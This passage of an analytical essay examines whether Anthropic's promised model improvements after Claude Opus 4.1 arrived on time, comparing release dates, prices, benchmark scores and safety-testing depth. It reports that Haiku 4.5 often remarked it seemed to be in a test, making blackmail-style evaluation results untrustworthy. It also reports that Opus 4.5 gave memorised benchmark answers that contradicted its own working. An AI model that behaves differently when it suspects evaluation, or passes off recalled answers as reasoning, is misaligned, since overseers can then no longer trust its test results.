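The natural reading of "substantially larger" is larger than the gains in Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had described one sentence earlier. Those gains would not take much to exceed, since Opus 4.1 had improved by two points on SWE-bench Verified. "Our models" could mean any of them, so a better Sonnet would count, though a customer who used only Opus might have expected a better Opus. Most people would probably take "the coming weeks" to mean anything up to about two months, and a company would normally say "months" for anything beyond three.

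A fair test of the promise is whether Anthropic released a model within about eight weeks that improved on an earlier one by clearly more than Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4.

### Why a company announces improvements early

Economists call it a preannouncement when a company announces a product before customers can buy it. Customers may then wait for it instead of switching to a rival, but they may also stop buying the company's current product.

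Suppose that moving from Claude to GPT-5 would cost a team S hours of rewriting instructions and retesting, and would then save it g hours a week. If the team expects Claude to catch up in T weeks, switching pays only when

g × T > S

Suppose switching to GPT-5 would take a team 40 hours of work and then save it three hours a week until a better Claude arrives. If the team expects no better Claude for 26 weeks, switching would save it 78 hours, so it should switch. If it expects one in eight weeks, switching would save only 24 hours, so it should stay. The promise can therefore keep a customer even if GPT-5 is the better model today, as long as the customer believes it and switching takes a lot of work. Users of Cursor or GitHub Copilot could switch with almost no work, so the promise gave them little reason to wait.

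*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), a standard paper on the subject by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, models a technology that becomes more valuable as more people use it. If a new technology is announced early, some buyers wait for it and the existing one gains fewer users. The newcomer can then win a market it would otherwise have lost, sometimes leaving buyers as a whole worse off. This applies only loosely to language models, because one company's choice of model has little effect on another's. A preannouncement might delay some switching but would be unlikely to decide the whole market.

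The harm a company does to its own sales by announcing its next product early is often called the Osborne effect, after a computer maker that went bankrupt in 1983. As the story goes, its customers stopped buying the current machine once they heard about the next one.

Opus 4.1 largely avoided this second effect. It was a drop-in replacement for Opus 4 at the same price, and API customers paid by the token, so they could adopt it in August and abandon it in October without wasting a purchase. Customers who thought a few weeks of use didn't justify the retesting could stay on Opus 4, and Anthropic would earn the same amount per token.

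The risk to revenue came later, from the new models' prices.

### The three releases

Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) dates the Sonnet 4.5 launch to 29 September. Haiku 4.5 followed about two weeks later, and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The last column gives the cost of a job that reads one million tokens and writes 100,000.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Days after Opus 4.1 | Price per million tokens, input and output | Example job |
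|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 0 | $15 and $75 | $22.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 55 | $3 and $15 | $4.50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October | 71 | $1 and $5 | $1.50 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 111 | $5 and $25 | $7.50 |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* recommends the new model "for all uses". A customer who switched to it from Opus 4.1 would have paid 80% less per token. Opus 4.5 cut the price of Opus by two-thirds, which Willison (2025) called "a big relief" in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

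Anthropic published results for Opus 4.1 and two of its successors side by side in the system card for Opus 4.5:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% | 77.2% | 80.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 40.9% | 43.8% | 62.3% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 44.4% | 61.4% | 66.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom support | 71.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
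| τ²-bench, retail | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.0% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| MMMU | 77.1% | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| MMMLU | 89.5% | 89.1% | 90.8% |

### Was Sonnet 4.5 a substantially larger improvement?

In coding, the later model scored 2.7 points higher than Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which is not a substantially larger improvement than the 2.0 points Opus 4.1 gained over Opus 4. The 2.7-point gain is about the size of its standard error if the two results are treated as independent.

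The test conditions also favoured Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a large thinking budget and an extra instruction to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, and to write its own tests first. Opus 4.1 had run without extended thinking, and Anthropic mentions no such instruction for it. Conditions can matter more than the choice of model. When Anthropic let Sonnet 4.5 make several attempts at each problem and used a scoring model to pick the best, its result rose to 82.0%. In Epoch AI's own setup, Sonnet 4.5 scored 71%, two points below Opus 4.1. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a big advance in coding.

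Sonnet 4.5 made large gains in other areas, scoring 17 points higher than Opus 4.1 on operating a computer and more than 26 points higher on telecom support. Anthropic also said it had watched the model work on a complex task for more than 30 hours, compared with the seven hours Fortune reported for Opus 4.

Sonnet 4.5 looks even better compared with Sonnet 4, the model it replaced. Sonnet 4 had scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so the gain was 4.5 points, more than twice that of Opus 4.1. On OSWorld, the score rose from 42.2% to 61.4%. This comparison is legitimate because Anthropic had promised improvements to "our models", and by this measure it kept its promise one day before eight weeks had passed.

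Haiku 4.5 improved on the previous Haiku, but its main advantage over Opus 4.1 was price. Particle News' *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 4.5, making near-frontier performance the free default* reports that it scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, about a point below Opus 4.1, at a fifteenth of the price per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* compares the model's coding with Sonnet 4's.

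### Opus 4.5 was larger, and late

Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 on all nine tests in the table. It solved 32 more problems on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 6.4 points that is statistically significant even if the two results are independent. Extended thinking does not explain the gain, because Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% without it and 80.6% with it. Epoch AI found a gain of four points, from 73% to 77%. On Epoch's overall index, Opus 4.5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.1, which had scored two points higher than Opus 4.

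Some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Opus 4.5 had memorised details of some SWE-bench fixes, and Anthropic found a similar problem with the AIME mathematics competition. On one question, the model's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237, which it had apparently seen before. Anthropic had tried to remove such material from the training data, but reworded copies got through.

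The gain in METR's time horizon was larger still. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It changed its set of tasks in late January 2026, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives a revised estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. The revised figure is the fairer one to compare with METR's current estimate of 1 hour 54 minutes for Opus 4.1, and is 2.8 times as long. The revised trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would have produced a factor of 1.8 over the 111 days between the two releases.

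These figures are rough. One of the main developers of METR's method had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Longer tasks should be harder, so the pattern suggests that METR had too few long tasks to measure this model well. Even at 3.5 hours, the horizon would be over 80% longer than Opus 4.1's, which was only 14% longer than Opus 4's.

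This was a substantially larger improvement by any reasonable standard, but it came almost sixteen weeks after the promise. Anthropic kept the promise as worded with Sonnet 4.5. A customer who took the promise to mean a much better coding model would have correctly expected one, but about two months too early.

### How much safety testing the new models received

The light testing of Opus 4.1 was part of a pattern. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment on Opus 4, relied on automated capability tests for the next three releases, and returned to a comprehensive assessment for Opus 4.5.

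| Model | Comprehensive assessment required? | Human trials and expert red-teaming on weapons? | Main comparison | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | No | No | Opus 4 | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Not treated as such; tests to rule out ASL-3 | No | Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 |

Sonnet 4.5 is the closest parallel to Opus 4.1. Anthropic decided that it was not "notably more capable", so the RSP did not require a comprehensive assessment. As with Opus 4.1, the company left out trials of how much the model would help people and red-teaming by outside biology experts. But it tested Sonnet 4.5 considerably more than it had tested Opus 4.1. It tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safety training, and brought back the second AI research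 suite and the staff survey. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, examined the model's alignment. The system card runs to about 150 pages, compared with 22 for the Opus 4.1 addendum.

In the same document, Anthropic credits Sonnet 4.5 with "substantial capability improvements". A model can be substantially better for customers without a fourfold gain in effective compute, but Sonnet 4.5 may have been close to that threshold. At the average pace in Anthropic's own estimates, about 35-fold a year, the 130 days since Opus 4 would have brought a 3.5-fold gain. The real figure may have been lower because Sonnet is a smaller model than Opus. Anthropic did not give that figure when it explained its decision, or say which earlier model it had used as the baseline for the rule. Both omissions matter more here than they did for Opus 4.1, which was probably far below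 the threshold.

Anthropic also placed Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, up from ASL-2 for Sonnet 4. It could not rule out that the new model had reached the ASL-3 weapons threshold, and the model scored about as well as the Opus models that already had ASL-3 protections. Those models included Opus 4.1, which had inherited its designation from Opus 4.

For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic ran automated tests in biology and autonomy to show that the model was below the ASL-3 thresholds. It called Haiku "not a frontier model" and found its results similar to those of Sonnet 4. It declined to report full results from the family of tests that includes blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku had often said that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results as a guide to how the model would behave in real situations.

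### What the later system cards added about Opus 4.1

In August, Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 on the second long virology task, against 0.72 for Opus 4. Anthropic later explained in the Sonnet 4.5 card that the score was lower because it had not used a version of Opus 4.1 without safety training for that test. Opus 4.1 may have known as much as Opus 4 but refused to use that knowledge. Capability tests are supposed to prevent refusals from lowering scores, and readers of the addendum had no way to know that this test had been run with a safety-trained model.

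The addendum said only that Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed similarly on political bias when asked to argue opposite sides of an issue. The Haiku card later reported that Opus 4.1 treated the two sides substantially differently in 14% of cases and Opus 4 in 10.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 150 pairs, in which case the difference would be five pairs. "Similarly" was a fair description, but including the figures in the addendum would have let readers judge that for themselves.

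### The full assessment of Opus 4.5

Anthropic said Opus 4.5 "warranted a comprehensive assessment" because of its strong results. The six-month limit would have required one anyway, since the model came out 186 days after Opus 4, two days past the limit. As intended, the limit prevented a third Opus model from relying on the May assessment.

Anthropic ran a trial with human experts, commissioned red-teaming from outside specialists and had the American government's testing centre, CAISI, question the model about biological threats. It used an earlier version of the model without safety training for the trial and the red-teaming, because these take longer than automated tests. One internal team wrote up the findings and another criticized them.

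Opus 4.5 matched or slightly beat its predecessors on most automated biology tests, but in the human trial it was "meaningfully more helpful" to experts planning how to make a virus. The experts scored much higher and made fewer critical errors with its help, but the remaining errors would still have caused their plans to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the ASL-4 weapons threshold, though less clearly than it would have liked.

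This is the best argument against relying on automated tests for small updates. On creative biology, for example, Opus 4.5 scored 0.524 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.488, a difference that would have looked unremarkable in an addendum. Similar automated scores are therefore less reassuring than they seemed in August, although a human trial would not necessarily have found a jump that the automated tests missed in Opus 4.1, which was a much smaller step.

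On AI research tests, Opus 4.5 roughly reached the thresholds below which Anthropic could rule out ASL-4 from scores alone. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. Anthropic had not needed a survey sixteen weeks earlier for Opus 4.1, which failed most of the same tests by wide margins.

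### Opus 4.6 to 4.8

Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The interval and the change in version number were almost the same as for Opus 4.1, but the testing was much broader. Anthropic lists new and harder tests of its safeguards, a comprehensive alignment assessment and the dangerous-capability evaluations required by the RSP. By the time Opus 4.7 followed in April, Anthropic had dropped the "notably more capable" rule, so it no longer had to choose between a comprehensive assessment and no further testing for that model or for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also pledged in the Opus 4.5 card to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Because that pledge depends on a model's capabilities, it could apply to an update numbered 4.7 or 4.8 as easily as to a new generation. Opus 4.8 was the last of the series before Opus 5,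 which Anthropic offers at the same price, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.
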